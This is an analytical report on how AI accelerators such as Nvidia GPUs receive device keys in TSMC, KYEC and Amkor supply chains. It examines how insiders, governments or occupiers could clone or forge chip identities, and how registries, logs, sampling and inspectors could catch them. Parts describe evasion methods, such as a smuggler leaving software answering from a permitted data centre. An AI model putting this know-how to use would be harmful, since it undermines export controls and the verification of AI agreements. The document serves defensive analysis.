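TSMC plans to spend $265 billion on 12 plants in the US, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The first Arizona fab has been making chips in volume since late 2024. By July 2026 it had made some of the first US-built dies for Nvidia's GB300, but these still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, according to Taiwan's Commercial Times, as cited in Saleem's *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's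 Arizona-Based Fab 21* (2026).

Final test comes after packaging, so it probably also happens in Asia. If Nvidia provisions GPUs at that stage, a GPU made in Arizona gets its identity in the same place as one made in Taiwan. If Nvidia provisions them at wafer sort, the place depends on whether Arizona wafers are sorted before or after they are flown to Asia, which isn't public.

Arizona is further behind on newer chips. Vera Rubin, which began shipping in volume in the third quarter of 2026, uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and TSMC doesn't expect volume production on that process in Arizona until the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The City of Phoenix says that even when all the fabs announced before this year's expansion are finished, Arizona will have only about 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below.

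Packaging has moved less than wafer production. TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (Electronics360, January 2026) projected that two such plants would open by 2028, but TSMC didn't specify in its December announcement when they would start or which chips they would handle. Amkor is also expanding in Arizona. It signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC in June (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*), and Nvidia agreed in July to pay it $1.5 billion in advance.

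KYEC approved up to $1.4 billion in July for a US chip-testing plant, according to Wang (2026), in *KYEC approves US$1.4 billion US plant to expand chip testing capacity*. The plant will be in Texas, and KYEC's general manager said in November that it was on schedule. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, reports that the extra packaging and test capacity Nvidia financed in its October agreements should become available from 2027 through 2028.

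Board and server assembly has moved furthest. Wistron's new plant in Fort Worth, Texas, makes boards that combine Nvidia's GPUs and CPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Built in Fort Worth*, and Foxconn has a GB300 server plant in Houston. But the GPU normally has its identity before that stage, so this move matters least for device keys.

A GPU could therefore start as a wafer in Arizona, cross the Pacific for packaging, and come back to Texas for its board. Some H200s may make an extra trip because the export licence that Nvidia received in February 2026 for sales to China requires an inspection in the US before the chips go to the customer. Nvidia's annual report doesn't describe what the inspectors look for, but the inspection would be a convenient time to challenge each chip and compare its certificate with the vendor's records.

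### The case for a few large factories

If vendors provision most of the world's accelerators in three or four buildings, an inspector can visit all of them often, and the vendors can feasibly vet everyone who has access to the provisioning machines. Test houses, like foundries, have far more to lose by cheating than their employees do. KYEC, for example, expects AI chips to bring in two-thirds of its revenue by 2027, and its board has approved an agreement for Nvidia to prepay for US test capacity.

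An engineer at King Yuan Electronics (KYEC) allegedly stole and resold more than 50 load boards (the circuit boards that connect chips to a tester) and other pieces of equipment. The loss was about $3.8 million, according to Ground News' *King Yuan Electronics recovers most stolen semiconductor test equipment, strengthens controls*. KYEC recovered more than 80 per cent of the items and said no data had leaked. A copied file of keys would be harder to notice than missing equipment.

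TSMC has had similar trouble. Investigators found that suspects in a 2025 case had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on TSMC's screens, according to nacicankaya. Focus Taiwan's *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft* (2026) reports that prosecutors indicted a TSMC employee and two other men in January 2026 over the theft of an older manufacturing process. In August, prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). None of these cases is known to involve device keys. They suggest that insiders at these companies will steal for enough money, and that Taiwan's prosecutors have experience pursuing them.

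Concentration also makes record-keeping easier. nacicankaya proposes that TSMC commit to its list of chip serial numbers without publishing the list. TSMC would hash each number, then hash the results together in pairs until one hash was left, and publish that hash. If someone later deleted a smuggled chip from the list, the list would no longer produce the published hash. One company could cover a large share of the world's AI chips this way at almost no cost.

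The published hash only proves that the list hasn't changed since TSMC made it. It wouldn't reveal dies that a dishonest employee left off at the start. nacicankaya considers a false original list "somewhat contrived". That seems right for a secret government programme that would have had to begin years ago, but less so for a few thousand spare dies.

### Two invented supply chains

One argument against concentration is that a single breach can affect more chips. If one test house injects the keys for 60 per cent of a year's accelerators, someone who copies its database can clone any of those chips. The breach may also affect several vendors at once, because even if each has its own signing key, the same administrators may maintain the testers that handle their chips.

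Safeguards that look separate can also fail together. Suppose the K1's vendor signs certificates at a remote site and relies on two safeguards against false requests: tags that the dies compute with secrets from wafer sort, and a comparison of the counts of good dies and finished packages.

In the joined chain, one company sorts the wafers, packages the chips and runs the final test, all in the foundry's country. In the split chain, the foundry sorts the wafers in one country, and an unrelated company packages and tests the chips in another.

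| Who is dishonest | Joined chain | Split chain |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator with access to all of the test company's systems | Has the secrets and can falsify both counts, so can obtain false certificates | Has no secrets and can falsify only one count |
| An engineer at the foundry | Has no secrets | Has the secrets, but needs an accomplice at final test |
| A government that can compel every company on its territory | Controls both steps | Controls one step |

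The vendor has paid for two safeguards in the joined chain, but one administrator can defeat both without colluding with anyone.

Some chains are split between companies or between countries, but not both. Using two unrelated companies in one country protects the vendor against a dishonest administrator but not against that country's government. Using one company with plants in two countries may protect against a government but not against a dishonest administrator, since an administrator at headquarters might be able to log in to both plants.

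### Adding sites or dividing the work

Nvidia gives resilience and redundancy as reasons for expanding outside Asia. Redundancy requires a second site that can do everything the first one does. This weakens security if each site can get a certificate without the other's help, because a forger can then target the weaker site.

Suppose each site has a 5 per cent chance per year of a breach that exposes all its secrets, and that breaches are independent. If one site does all the work, a forger has a 5 per cent chance of success each year. If two sites each do all the work, breaching either is enough, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent. If the two sites do half the steps each and a forger needs the secrets of both, it falls to 0.05² = 0.25 per cent. Running two such pairs would give the vendor redundancy at a risk of about 0.5 per cent. The real figures for divided work would be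 higher, because breaches are not fully independent when sites use the same test equipment and software, as they often do, and staff move between companies.

Adding complete sites does less harm if the danger is cloning. Suppose the two sites each inject keys into half the chips. A breach is almost twice as likely as with one site, but it exposes half as many chips, so the expected loss is the same. If each site has its own signing key, the vendor would also have to revoke only half as many certificates after a breach. But a smuggler who knew which site had leaked could try to buy chips that came from there.

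Most of the new plants spread the work across more sites but not more companies. TSMC runs the Arizona fabs. KYEC runs the plant in Singapore and will run the one in Texas, where its headquarters might have access to the same systems. SPIL's expansion in Taiwan, due by mid-2029, should be convenient for Nvidia, but it puts interposer manufacture, assembly and testing under the same management.

A supply chain entirely in the United States might have TSMC making the wafers, Amkor packaging them, and KYEC testing the chips. Three separate companies would do the work, but all three plants would be under US jurisdiction. US regulators would probably welcome that, but another country that had to rely on the chips' identities might not.

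Shipping wafers from Arizona to Taiwan, which American officials want to end, could help protect against cloned or forged chip identities. If TSMC sorted the wafers in Arizona and an unrelated company did the final test in Taiwan, Nvidia could compare reports from two companies in two countries before it certified a GPU. No public evidence shows that Nvidia does this. Once packaging and testing move to the US, Nvidia would have to keep one of the steps abroad to get the same protection.

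## Could a government force a site to forge identities?

A government could probably make a factory on its territory hand over any keys and records the factory holds. In most places it would have a weaker legal basis for ordering the factory to create false identities, and no government is publicly known to have done this to a chip maker. The US government has less need to go through a factory than other governments do, because most of the vendors that control root signing keys are American.

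### Four possible orders

Suppose a government wants false K1 identities and has power over one company in the supply chain. The table lists four orders it could give, starting with the one that involves the fewest people. The head counts are rough guesses and leave out officials and lawyers.

| Order | What the government gets | Employees who must know | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over records | Clones, if the records contain device keys | 1–3 | An entry in an access log; nothing in the chips |
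| Use a signing key | Forged identities | 2–6 | The HSM's log and the false certificates themselves |
| Alter a test program | Copied keys, false certificate requests or open debug ports | 5–15 | Old program versions and, for some changes, wrong fuses |
| Alter a mask | Chips that leak their keys or make guessable ones | 20 or more | A permanent change in every chip printed with the mask |

An order for records is the easiest kind to keep quiet, but it helps a government forge identities only if the records contain secrets. If the K1 generates its own key, the factory can hand over only public keys, and the government has to get somebody to act dishonestly to forge an identity. An ordinary search warrant is much more dangerous if the vendor chooses key injection, because the factory's records may then include private keys.

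*Certified Lies* (Soghoian and Stamm, 2010) analysed how a government could force the companies that certify websites to sign false certificates. Such a company can issue one simply by skipping its usual identity check. Soghoian and Stamm expected a government to demand an intermediate certificate, which it could reuse indefinitely without the company knowing what the government signed. The K1 equivalent would be a new provisioner certificate. The vendor could issue one, but a test house with only a provisioner's key normally couldn't, so an order to the vendor would be more useful to a government.

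Soghoian and Stamm had no direct evidence that any government had done this, but they found a company marketing surveillance equipment that seemed designed for it. They pointed out that a government that signs false certificates with its own key leaves proof of its involvement, while if it compels a company to sign, the proof implicates the company instead.

### What US law allows

The U.S. Code's *§ 1805. Issuance of order*, part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), lets a judge approve secret surveillance of a foreign power or its agents. The judge can order a carrier, landlord, custodian "or other specified person" to provide the necessary "information, facilities, or technical assistance". That person must protect the operation's secrecy, is paid the going rate, and is immune from lawsuits for helping.

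If a suspected spy rented a K1 for confidential computing, the government could argue that a false certificate is "technical assistance", since it would let a program pose as the chip and read the spy's data. No public ruling seems to have tested this argument. The government would find it much harder to stretch the same power to a false location report or false accounts under an AI agreement, because deceiving a foreign inspector isn't surveillance.

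FISA has similar provisions for secret physical searches. The text on OpenJurist covers property that agents may have "seized, altered, or reproduced", and a custodian can again be compelled to help. Copying one target's device key would fit "reproduced", but copying the keys of every chip a test house had made would be hard to justify, because the search has to concern property connected to a foreign power or its agent.

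Soghoian and Stamm call the American laws on compelled assistance "remarkably broad". They mention a secure email provider that had to put a back door in its product, and a company that had to switch on the microphone in a suspect's car. A federal appeals court ruled in 2003, apparently in the car case, that the company shouldn't have had to comply, because the eavesdropping disabled its emergency service and the law allows only minimal interference. A chip vendor couldn't easily make that objection, because a false certificate wouldn't interrupt anyone's service.

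Section 702 of FISA is more clearly a power to demand data. It requires communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. It lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under a one-year certification that a court approved in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The companies still have to comply, but that duty doesn't require them to issue a false statement.

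### China, Taiwan and Malaysia

China's law covers more people and is vaguer about what they must do. The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and keep its secrets. Intelligence officers can enter restricted places, take files and other items, requisition buildings and install their own equipment. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention or a criminal charge.

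The law's term "support" could easily cover false certificates, though the law doesn't mention them. People may report officers who abuse their powers, but the law doesn't require a judge to approve a demand first. At least on paper, that makes a demand harder for a company to resist than one under FISA.

The law, as translated on China Justice Observer, authorises intelligence work "in and outside China", but the government has most power over people and property inside the country. TSMC, Amkor and Foxconn all have plants there, though none is a known site for provisioning Nvidia's accelerators. The danger is that an engineer at one of these plants could log in to a system that the company also uses in Taiwan. An employee elsewhere with family in China might also feel unable to refuse.

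The *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) is narrower. Article 41 requires logistics, telecommunications and internet companies to help with espionage investigations. That would cover a courier carrying chips, but the article doesn't name manufacturers.

Taiwan's courts can order the seizure of evidence, which would include a factory's records. Its Communication Security and Surveillance Act requires active help with interception, but only from telecommunications and postal companies. In a crisis the president can issue emergency decrees, which could presumably go further, but the legislature has to confirm them within ten days. Taiwan also protects its factories from foreign demands. Under its National Security Act, anyone who passes core chip technology to China or another foreign power faces up to 12 years in prison, though it is unclear whether a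 device key counts as core technology.

Malaysian authorities can also demand documents. The Communications and Multimedia Act requires licensed communications companies to help protect national security, but a test house isn't one. The National Security Council Act of 2016 is more relevant, because it lets officials take temporary possession of buildings and equipment in a declared security area. Officials could use the Official Secrets Act to keep such an operation secret. None of these Taiwanese and Malaysian laws expressly lets the government order a company to sign a false statement.

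### Precedents

The longest-running precedent is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. According to an internal CIA history obtained by The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and had it sell machines whose codes they could break. The Germans left in 1993, and the CIA stayed until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known about the operation since 1993.

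Few of Crypto AG's employees knew about the operation, but others became suspicious. The company fired one engineer in 1977 after he apparently fixed the weakness in Syria's machines. Iran jailed a salesman, Hans Bühler, for nine months in 1992, and he later spoke publicly about his suspicions. The operation continued for about another 25 years.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has also altered equipment without the manufacturer's help. In a 2010 internal newsletter, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, an NSA manager described intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, installing implants, and sending it on. A photograph shows staff opening a Cisco box. Like the server implants that Hudson and others built, this method is better suited to spying on a customer than to forging a GPU's identity.

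The NSA promoted Dual_EC, the random number algorithm with a suspicious constant, through a standard. NIST published the standard in 2006, and two Microsoft researchers showed the following year how the algorithm could hide a back door. In 2013, The New York Times reported from Edward Snowden's documents that the NSA had written the standard. Reuters then reported that the agency had paid RSA $10 million to make the algorithm the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report on hardware for enforcing AI agreements, describes the NSA's role as speculation, which seems too cautious given these documents.

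Intruders also exploited the algorithm by replacing the constant in Juniper's firewalls with one of their own, which should have let them decrypt the traffic. A government that orders a weakness in the K1's random number generator would run the same risk of others exploiting it.

The FBI's dispute with Apple in 2016 is the closest precedent for a forced signature. The FBI had the locked iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that removed the limits on guessing the passcode, and to sign it so that the phone would run it. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. Apple estimated the job would take six to ten people two to four weeks.

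Apple refused and fought the order publicly. A judge in New York rejected a similar request in a drug case, and the FBI dropped the California case after somebody else unlocked the phone. No appeals court ever decided whether a company can be forced to sign software. Signing a false K1 certificate would take far less work than writing Apple's software, so a vendor would have a weak argument that the order was too burdensome. But the vendor would have to certify something false, whereas Apple would have been signing software it really had written.

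### Would a government bother?

If anyone discovered the forgery, the factory would lose customers and the country might lose some of its chip industry. After the photograph of the opened Cisco box appeared, Cisco's chief executive wrote to President Obama, complaining that such operations undermined trust in American technology. Taiwan has more to lose, since its economy and much of its diplomatic weight depend on TSMC. But these risks only deter a government that expects to be caught, and a government may not expect that if the order involves two people and leaves one line in a log.

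Whistleblowers are a bigger problem for plans that involve many people. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of revealing the secret. Over five years, a secret shared by 3 people has a 26 per cent chance of getting out (1 − 0.98¹⁵). With 20 people, the chance is 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A suspicious employee may also fail to convince anyone, as happened at Crypto AG.

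The US government's strongest reason to leave the factories alone is that it can go to the vendor instead. Nvidia controls the root key and runs the server that reports whether a certificate is valid. It also needs export licences from Washington, so an official could pressure the company without a court order. A vendor could also sign a new provisioner certificate without anyone in Taiwan knowing.

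Congress can also tell vendors openly what to build. On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved attaching three chip export bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). These are probably the three that Newsroom America listed in November, which included the Chip Security Act. Requiring a location check, as that act would, is different from falsifying one, but a foreign buyer may reasonably notice that the same government has power over the companies that design the check and certify the keys.

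China and Taiwan have no such power over Nvidia, so a factory would be more useful to them. Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and support against China, and secretly sabotaging an American vendor would put that at risk. Taiwan would have less reason to refuse a quiet American request for help. Alliances can also make such operations easier. The CIA and West German intelligence owned Crypto AG together, and Swiss intelligence kept quiet about it.

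### If an army takes the factory

An invader could take whatever was in the building and force the staff to operate it. But an invasion, unlike a secret order, is public, so the vendor could start revoking certificates at once.

| What the occupier captures | What it could do | What the vendor could save |
|---|---|---|
| Design files and masks | Read secrets built into the design; make more dies | Nothing in chips already sold; new secrets in the next model |
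| Copies of injected device keys | Clone every chip in the records | Only chips that can accept new keys |
| An HSM with a signing key | Forge identities | Genuine chips on a trusted list of public keys |
| Public keys and certificates | Very little | Everything |
| Finished chips in the warehouse | Use their genuine identities | Every chip already delivered |

An HSM may erase its keys if somebody tries to open it, but it works normally for an occupier who has the PINs. The vendor can prepare for this by making the HSM require authorization from another country each day. One certificate company told Soghoian and Stamm that it had a "kill switch" it could use if a government gave it orders, to wipe the data at its data centre and move elsewhere. A chip vendor could have a similar switch, provided staff had time to use it or it worked remotely.

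After revoking the site's signing key, the vendor could still recognize genuine chips only if their public keys were on a list outside the occupier's reach. Suppose the test house provisions 2,000 K1s a day and sends its list abroad once a week. In the worst case, 14,000 chips worth $420 million would be missing from the copy abroad. If the test house sent the list daily, at most 2,000 chips would be missing, and many of those would still be in the captured building.

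No list can help chips whose injected keys the occupier has copied. An occupier that kept the factory running could also make working accelerators without valid identities, and it might care more about that than about deceiving a verifier.

### States that distrust each other's factories

Most research on chip security assumes that somebody in the supply chain is honest. Baker and colleagues consider an agreement between rivals, such as the United States and China, in which one state's chip designers, factories, cloud companies and users may all work together to deceive the other. The other state then has little reason to trust the vendor's signature on a device certificate, because the vendor may be part of the deception.

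They conclude that security features inside AI chips face "severe, unsolved" problems in this situation. One remedy is for vendors to disclose the relevant parts of their designs. Inspectors would take apart a random sample of chips, compare them with the design, and check the design itself for back doors. To save time, they could strip many copies of a chip at once, each down to a different layer. The states would also have to agree on how to generate keys and revoke stolen ones. If the existing chips proved unsuitable, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

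Baker and colleagues therefore also propose devices outside the chip, such as network cable taps and power meters, which both sides would inspect before installation. These devices could be added to existing data centres. They check what the chips do without relying on the chips' own keys, so a forged device certificate alone wouldn't be enough to evade them.

Aarne and Petrie describe how two blocs that distrust each other could share a design. Each bloc makes its own version of a small security processor, and the device locks if their outputs don't match. A third country could trust the result as long as the blocs didn't collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. If each processor also had a key that its own bloc certified, a government could forge only half of an identity. But both processors would have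 to be inside an enclosure that neither bloc could secretly open, which would be difficult to design.

For production, Aarne and Petrie want someone other than the manufacturer to test the chips, with each chip going to a randomly chosen test site. Observers from each bloc would watch the factories, and inspectors would examine 1 in 1,000 finished devices in detail. If a government had altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), but only a 1 per cent chance if it had altered 10.

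Aarne and Petrie expect such oversight to make production a harder target than other parts of the system. That is plausible for altered masks and test programs, which observers can inspect. It is less convincing for a stolen signing key, because a forged identity that exists only in software will never appear in a sample of chips. The observers would also have to watch the signing and check that the number of certificates matches the number of chips.

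Scher and Thiergart point to a simpler option that states could use immediately: letting foreign inspectors into data centres to count the chips and install cameras. The inspectors could count the chips in the room without trusting a factory's signature. They would still need another way to find chips elsewhere, and Aarne and Petrie warn that a government may be able to make its companies falsify the records.

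## How could a false identity be caught after the factory?

A buyer can rarely recognise a false identity from one chip and its attestation report. Most useful checks compare records from several places or involve taking chips apart, and each misses some false identities.

| Check | Cloned identity | Forged identity | Altered hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for one key in two places | Works if the original is also in use | No | No |
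| Public log of certificates | No | Works if the vendor compares it with delivered chips | No |
| Published hash of the foundry's chip list | No | Works only if the forger invented the chip number | No |
| Taking random chips apart | No | No | Works if many chips are altered |
| New key added by the owner | Blocks later use of factory copies | Blocks later forgeries, but only in the owner's systems | No |
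| Inspectors in the factory | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |

### One key in two places

Suppose the K1 with serial number 4711 answers a server in Dallas within 10 milliseconds and, a minute later, answers one in Singapore just as fast. A chip in one place could not reply to both servers that quickly over a network, and nobody can move a chip 16,000 kilometres in a minute, so a second copy of its device key x must exist.

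But someone has to see both answers to notice the duplicate. A customer's verifier can run inside the customer's protected virtual machine on the rented server, as Gu and colleagues describe, so the attestation report need not go to anyone else. A regulator in Dallas and a customer in Singapore would each see one ordinary K1. Nvidia is better placed to notice, because verifiers check with its server whether certificates are still valid. Even so, a verifier can reuse the server's response for up to a day, and a cloud company could send all its queries through one address.

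A careful user of a clone makes sure that the two copies never answer from different places. A smuggler can leave a program replying from the permitted data centre and never request a report from the real chip, which still computes abroad. A cloud company that wants to read its customers' data can clone a K1 in its own building, where both copies answer from the same location.

A thief who has copied factory records is more likely to be caught, because the original chips belong to other people. Suppose half of all K1s report regularly to a server that compares locations. If the thief runs ten clones chosen at random, the chance that none of the originals reports is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

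*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying a GPU by small timing differences in how it reaches its memory, and tying those timings to a location on the network. An ordinary customer can use the method on a consumer card without a vendor key. If someone had recorded the K1's timings when it was new, a different GPU that held x should fail to match them. A dishonest server owner might still be able to falsify the measurements, and the first recording has to come from the genuine chip.

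### Public logs of certificates

A forged identity has no original that could turn up elsewhere. The vendor can find a forgery by matching every certificate to a delivered chip, as it can with scrap inside the factory, but this would miss certificates signed with a stolen key, because the forger won't report them.

Website certificates had the same problem. Under Certificate Transparency, the companies that certify websites enter each certificate in public logs designed to reveal any later change. According to nacicankaya, the logs have recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013, and Google's Chrome browser now requires certificates to be logged. If K1 verifiers also rejected unlogged certificates, a forger would have to log each forged certificate publicly, and the vendor could spot those it had never issued.

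A log helps less if the forger slipped a false request past the vendor's signing site, because the vendor then has a record of issuing the certificate. Only comparing the number of certificates with deliveries would expose the false one, and outsiders can't do that accurately. Suppose the log lists 730,000 K1 certificates in a year, and 500 of them are false. An analyst who can estimate the vendor's output to within 5 per cent has a margin of error of 36,500, too wide to reveal the 500. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry group Trusted Computing Group, makes a similar point about software logs, which prevent an operator from hiding a malicious version but don't guarantee that anyone has inspected it.

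Instead of signing each chip's certificate, a vendor could also list genuine chips in a registry. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* allows a chip to sign its own certificate, which the verifier then looks up in the registry. The appliance that provisions OpenTitan chips sends their certificates to such a registry, which buyers can check when the chips arrive. Self-signed certificates leave no vendor signing key to steal, and the vendor can remove one bad chip from the registry without affecting the rest. Anyone who can add entries can forge identities, so OpenTitan requires the registry to authenticate whoever adds them. OpenTitan also acknowledges that a registry requires as much trust as the vendor's certificates.

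### A commitment to TSMC's chip list

Under nacicankaya's proposal, TSMC would publish a single hash, called the root, for its list of chip serial numbers. This applies the idea behind these logs to a private list. To prove that a chip was on the list, TSMC would give an inspector the chip's number and the hash it was paired with at each level. A list of 4 million chips has 22 levels, so the proof needs 22 hashes, or 704 bytes. The inspector would then recalculate the root and compare it with the published one. TSMC would publish a new root for each batch and could keep the batch's size secret.

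The numbers typically encode the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it, so someone might guess a number and check it against the hashes in a proof. TSMC could prevent this by adding a random value to each entry before hashing it.

An inspector can read a chip's number through test pins on the board, without opening the package. A smuggler can blow more of the fuses that store the number but can't restore blown ones, so they can't change it to any value they like. But the number isn't secret, so a program posing as a K1 can report the number of any real die. Checking the list would expose a forger who invented a number, but not one who copied it from a scrapped die. The list is more useful for chips that an inspector can physically examine.

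The root can't prove that the list was true from the start. In reply, nacicankaya argues that a cheat would have had to plan the false list years ahead. That argument gets weaker with each new batch, because by then everyone knows what the list is for. Smugglers already have a motive. In December 2025, US authorities shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs to China.

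Leaving chips off the list is risky, though, because an inspector who found a single unlisted chip could prove the list false. Adding dies that never existed is safer for a cheat and creates spare numbers for forged identities. The vendor and the test house could make both kinds of lie harder by publishing roots for their own records of the same dies at the same time. Inspectors comparing the lists would then find a false entry unless all three companies had helped to fake it.

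### How many chips to take apart

Suppose an inspector looking for altered circuits picks n chips at random from a large batch in which a share f is altered. Each pick has a 1 − f chance of being a normal chip, so the chance of missing every altered chip is

(1 − f)ⁿ

To be 95 per cent confident of finding at least one altered chip, an inspector needs a sample of about 3/f chips, where f is the fraction altered. That is about 300 chips if one in a hundred is altered, and about 3,000 if one in a thousand is. At $30,000 per chip, the samples would cost $9 million and $90 million.

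The formula holds only if the inspector recognises every altered chip in the sample. Puschner and colleagues found only 7 of 10 changes in their 28-nanometre chip. If each altered chip had one such change, the formula would be (1 − 0.7f)ⁿ, and the sample would have to grow from 300 to about 430. If the microscope can't show the change at all, as is usually the case with changes to dopants, a larger sample doesn't help.

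Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by scanning only certain parts of the chip, such as the security module. Caliptra, one such module, takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre, according to the Open Compute Project. At the pace Puschner and colleagues managed, photographing one layer of that area would take a little over 9 hours per chip, so 300 chips would take one microscope nearly four months. Current accelerators have finer features and would probably take longer. Baker and colleagues also warn that the security module could be a decoy, so the inspector would have to confirm that it is properly connected to the rest of the chip.

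Sampling works badly against an attacker who alters only a few chips. Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015), in *TPAD*, calculate that an inspector would have to destroy 8 per cent of a batch of 100,000 chips for a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of 50 altered chips. In a batch of 10,000 with 5 altered chips, the share rises to 58 per cent. (The exact figures are slightly higher, about 9 and 60 per cent.) If only one chip in the 10,000 is altered, the inspector has to destroy 99 per cent of the batch.

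Wu and colleagues propose adding circuits that check the chip's results while it runs. One circuit predicts some property of each result, another calculates that property from the actual result, and a mismatch raises an alarm. The designers keep part of the checking rule out of the layout and load it after manufacture, so the foundry can't easily make a change that passes the check. The extra circuits add 7.4 per cent to the area of one specialised design, but as much as 165 per cent to a general-purpose processor. They don't target changes that leak data through radio signals or power use without altering results. A foundry might use such a change to steal a device key.

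### What cloud companies check on delivery

In January 2026, NIST brought chip makers and their customers together to discuss tracing chips through the supply chain. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026) presented the view of cloud and computer companies. Jeff Andersen of Google and Eric Eilertson of Microsoft spoke about "Trustworthy Ingestion of Secure Silicon", meaning how a cloud company accepts new secure chips into service. They said cloud companies must verify that their secure hardware is authentic, because they deploy it at scale and customers rely on it to keep their data confidential and intact. They also said the companies can't do this alone, which is plausible because a cloud company first handles a chip months after someone in a factory could have copied its key.

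Mike Borza of Synopsys, a chip-design software company, tells Semiconductor Engineering that a buyer can do a basic check on delivery by verifying the signatures on a device's certificate and testing whether the device has the matching private key. A device with a copied key or a forged certificate would also pass, so his claim that devices that pass are authentic is too strong.

Cloud companies can add their own evidence. According to the Trusted Computing Group, they can check whether an approved vendor made a device, whether it appeared where it should have in the supply chain, and whether it is in the expected data centre. A forged identity that exists only in software would fail these checks, since no shipment would contain a device with that identity. A NIST practice guide also lists tools from Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise that compare the parts of a delivered computer with the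 maker's record. These tools should detect a GPU swapped during shipping, but not a fraud that took place before the maker wrote the record.

False alarms are a practical obstacle. The Trusted Computing Group points out that AI supercomputers have few spare parts, and that one false alarm could lead an operator to reject hardware worth millions. An operator that has seen many false alarms may also start to ignore real ones.

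Companies haven't agreed on how to share the records these checks need. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) reports that workshop participants agreed the problem was too large for any one company. But they were reluctant to expose proprietary data, few wanted to give up their own tracking systems, and they didn't agree on who should pay. The cloud group's short-term goal was to agree on a minimum set of data about each chip. NIST planned to start work on a prototype in mid-2026 and will probably hold another workshop in spring 2027.

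### A key the factory never had

A data-centre operator can make stolen factory secrets less useful by adding its own secret to the chip. Caliptra reserves 32 bytes of fuses for this "field entropy", and the CHIPS Alliance allows an owner to fill them after manufacturing.

Suppose a Caliptra chip has a factory secret d, and the owner adds a random number r. When the chip restarts, it derives a new key pair from d and r, and uses its original device key to sign a certificate for the new public key. The owner records that public key and then accepts only reports whose signatures trace back to it. A thief who copied d at the factory can still reproduce the original device key, but can't calculate the new one without r.

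The owner should use more than 8 bytes of the space, because 8 bytes would give r only 64 bits, which a government that already had d might be able to guess. One slot may not be enough, since the Open Compute Project describes the space in one place as four slots of 8 bytes and in another as two slots of 16. The fuses can't be reset, so someone who buys the chip second-hand may find no slots left.

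The owner can also sign a certificate for the new key with its own root. According to a draft specification from the Open Compute Project, the owner then needs to trust the vendor's certificates only when it accepts the chip. If a thief later steals the vendor's signing key, the owner's verifiers will still reject forgeries made with it. The owner's certificate would also make revoking a factory's signing key less disruptive, because the chips could keep working inside that owner's data centres, although outside customers who relied on the vendor's root would still reject them.

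None of this proves that the chip was genuine on arrival. When the owner first registers the new key, the cryptographic evidence for that key is a signature made with the original device key. A thief who has the original key can sign a certificate for their own key pair and, if they can intercept the connection, get the owner to register the thief's key instead. The Open Compute Project therefore tells owners not to rely on the original identity alone during this first registration, and to protect the procedure against remote interception. An owner could do this by connecting each new chip directly to a trusted computer in a closed room.

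Even that wouldn't expose a device with a forged certificate, which could accept r and derive a new key as a genuine device would. A chip with a hidden circuit that leaks keys could also leak the new one. Someone who reads the fuses of a chip returned for repair may get both d and r. The new key's certificate has no revocation service of its own, so the owner has to keep a list of the keys it accepts.

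A regulator that doesn't trust the owner could register the new key itself during a physical inspection. Clones made earlier from factory records would then fail the regulator's checks. The owner could fill any remaining slots and change the key again, but the chip would no longer match the regulator's record.

### Inspectors in the fabrication plant

Under an international agreement, inspectors could look for dishonesty while the chips were still being made. Scher and Thiergart propose human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews, and inventory audits. They rate this as highly feasible and think it could be ready in less than a year.

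Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would go further and lock some manufacturing machines to one design. The plant could switch to another only if a representative of the international body authorised it. Staff would have background checks, and chips would travel between sites in packaging that shows if it has been opened. A trusted facility would destroy failed devices. The overseers would also pay outside teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat these measures.

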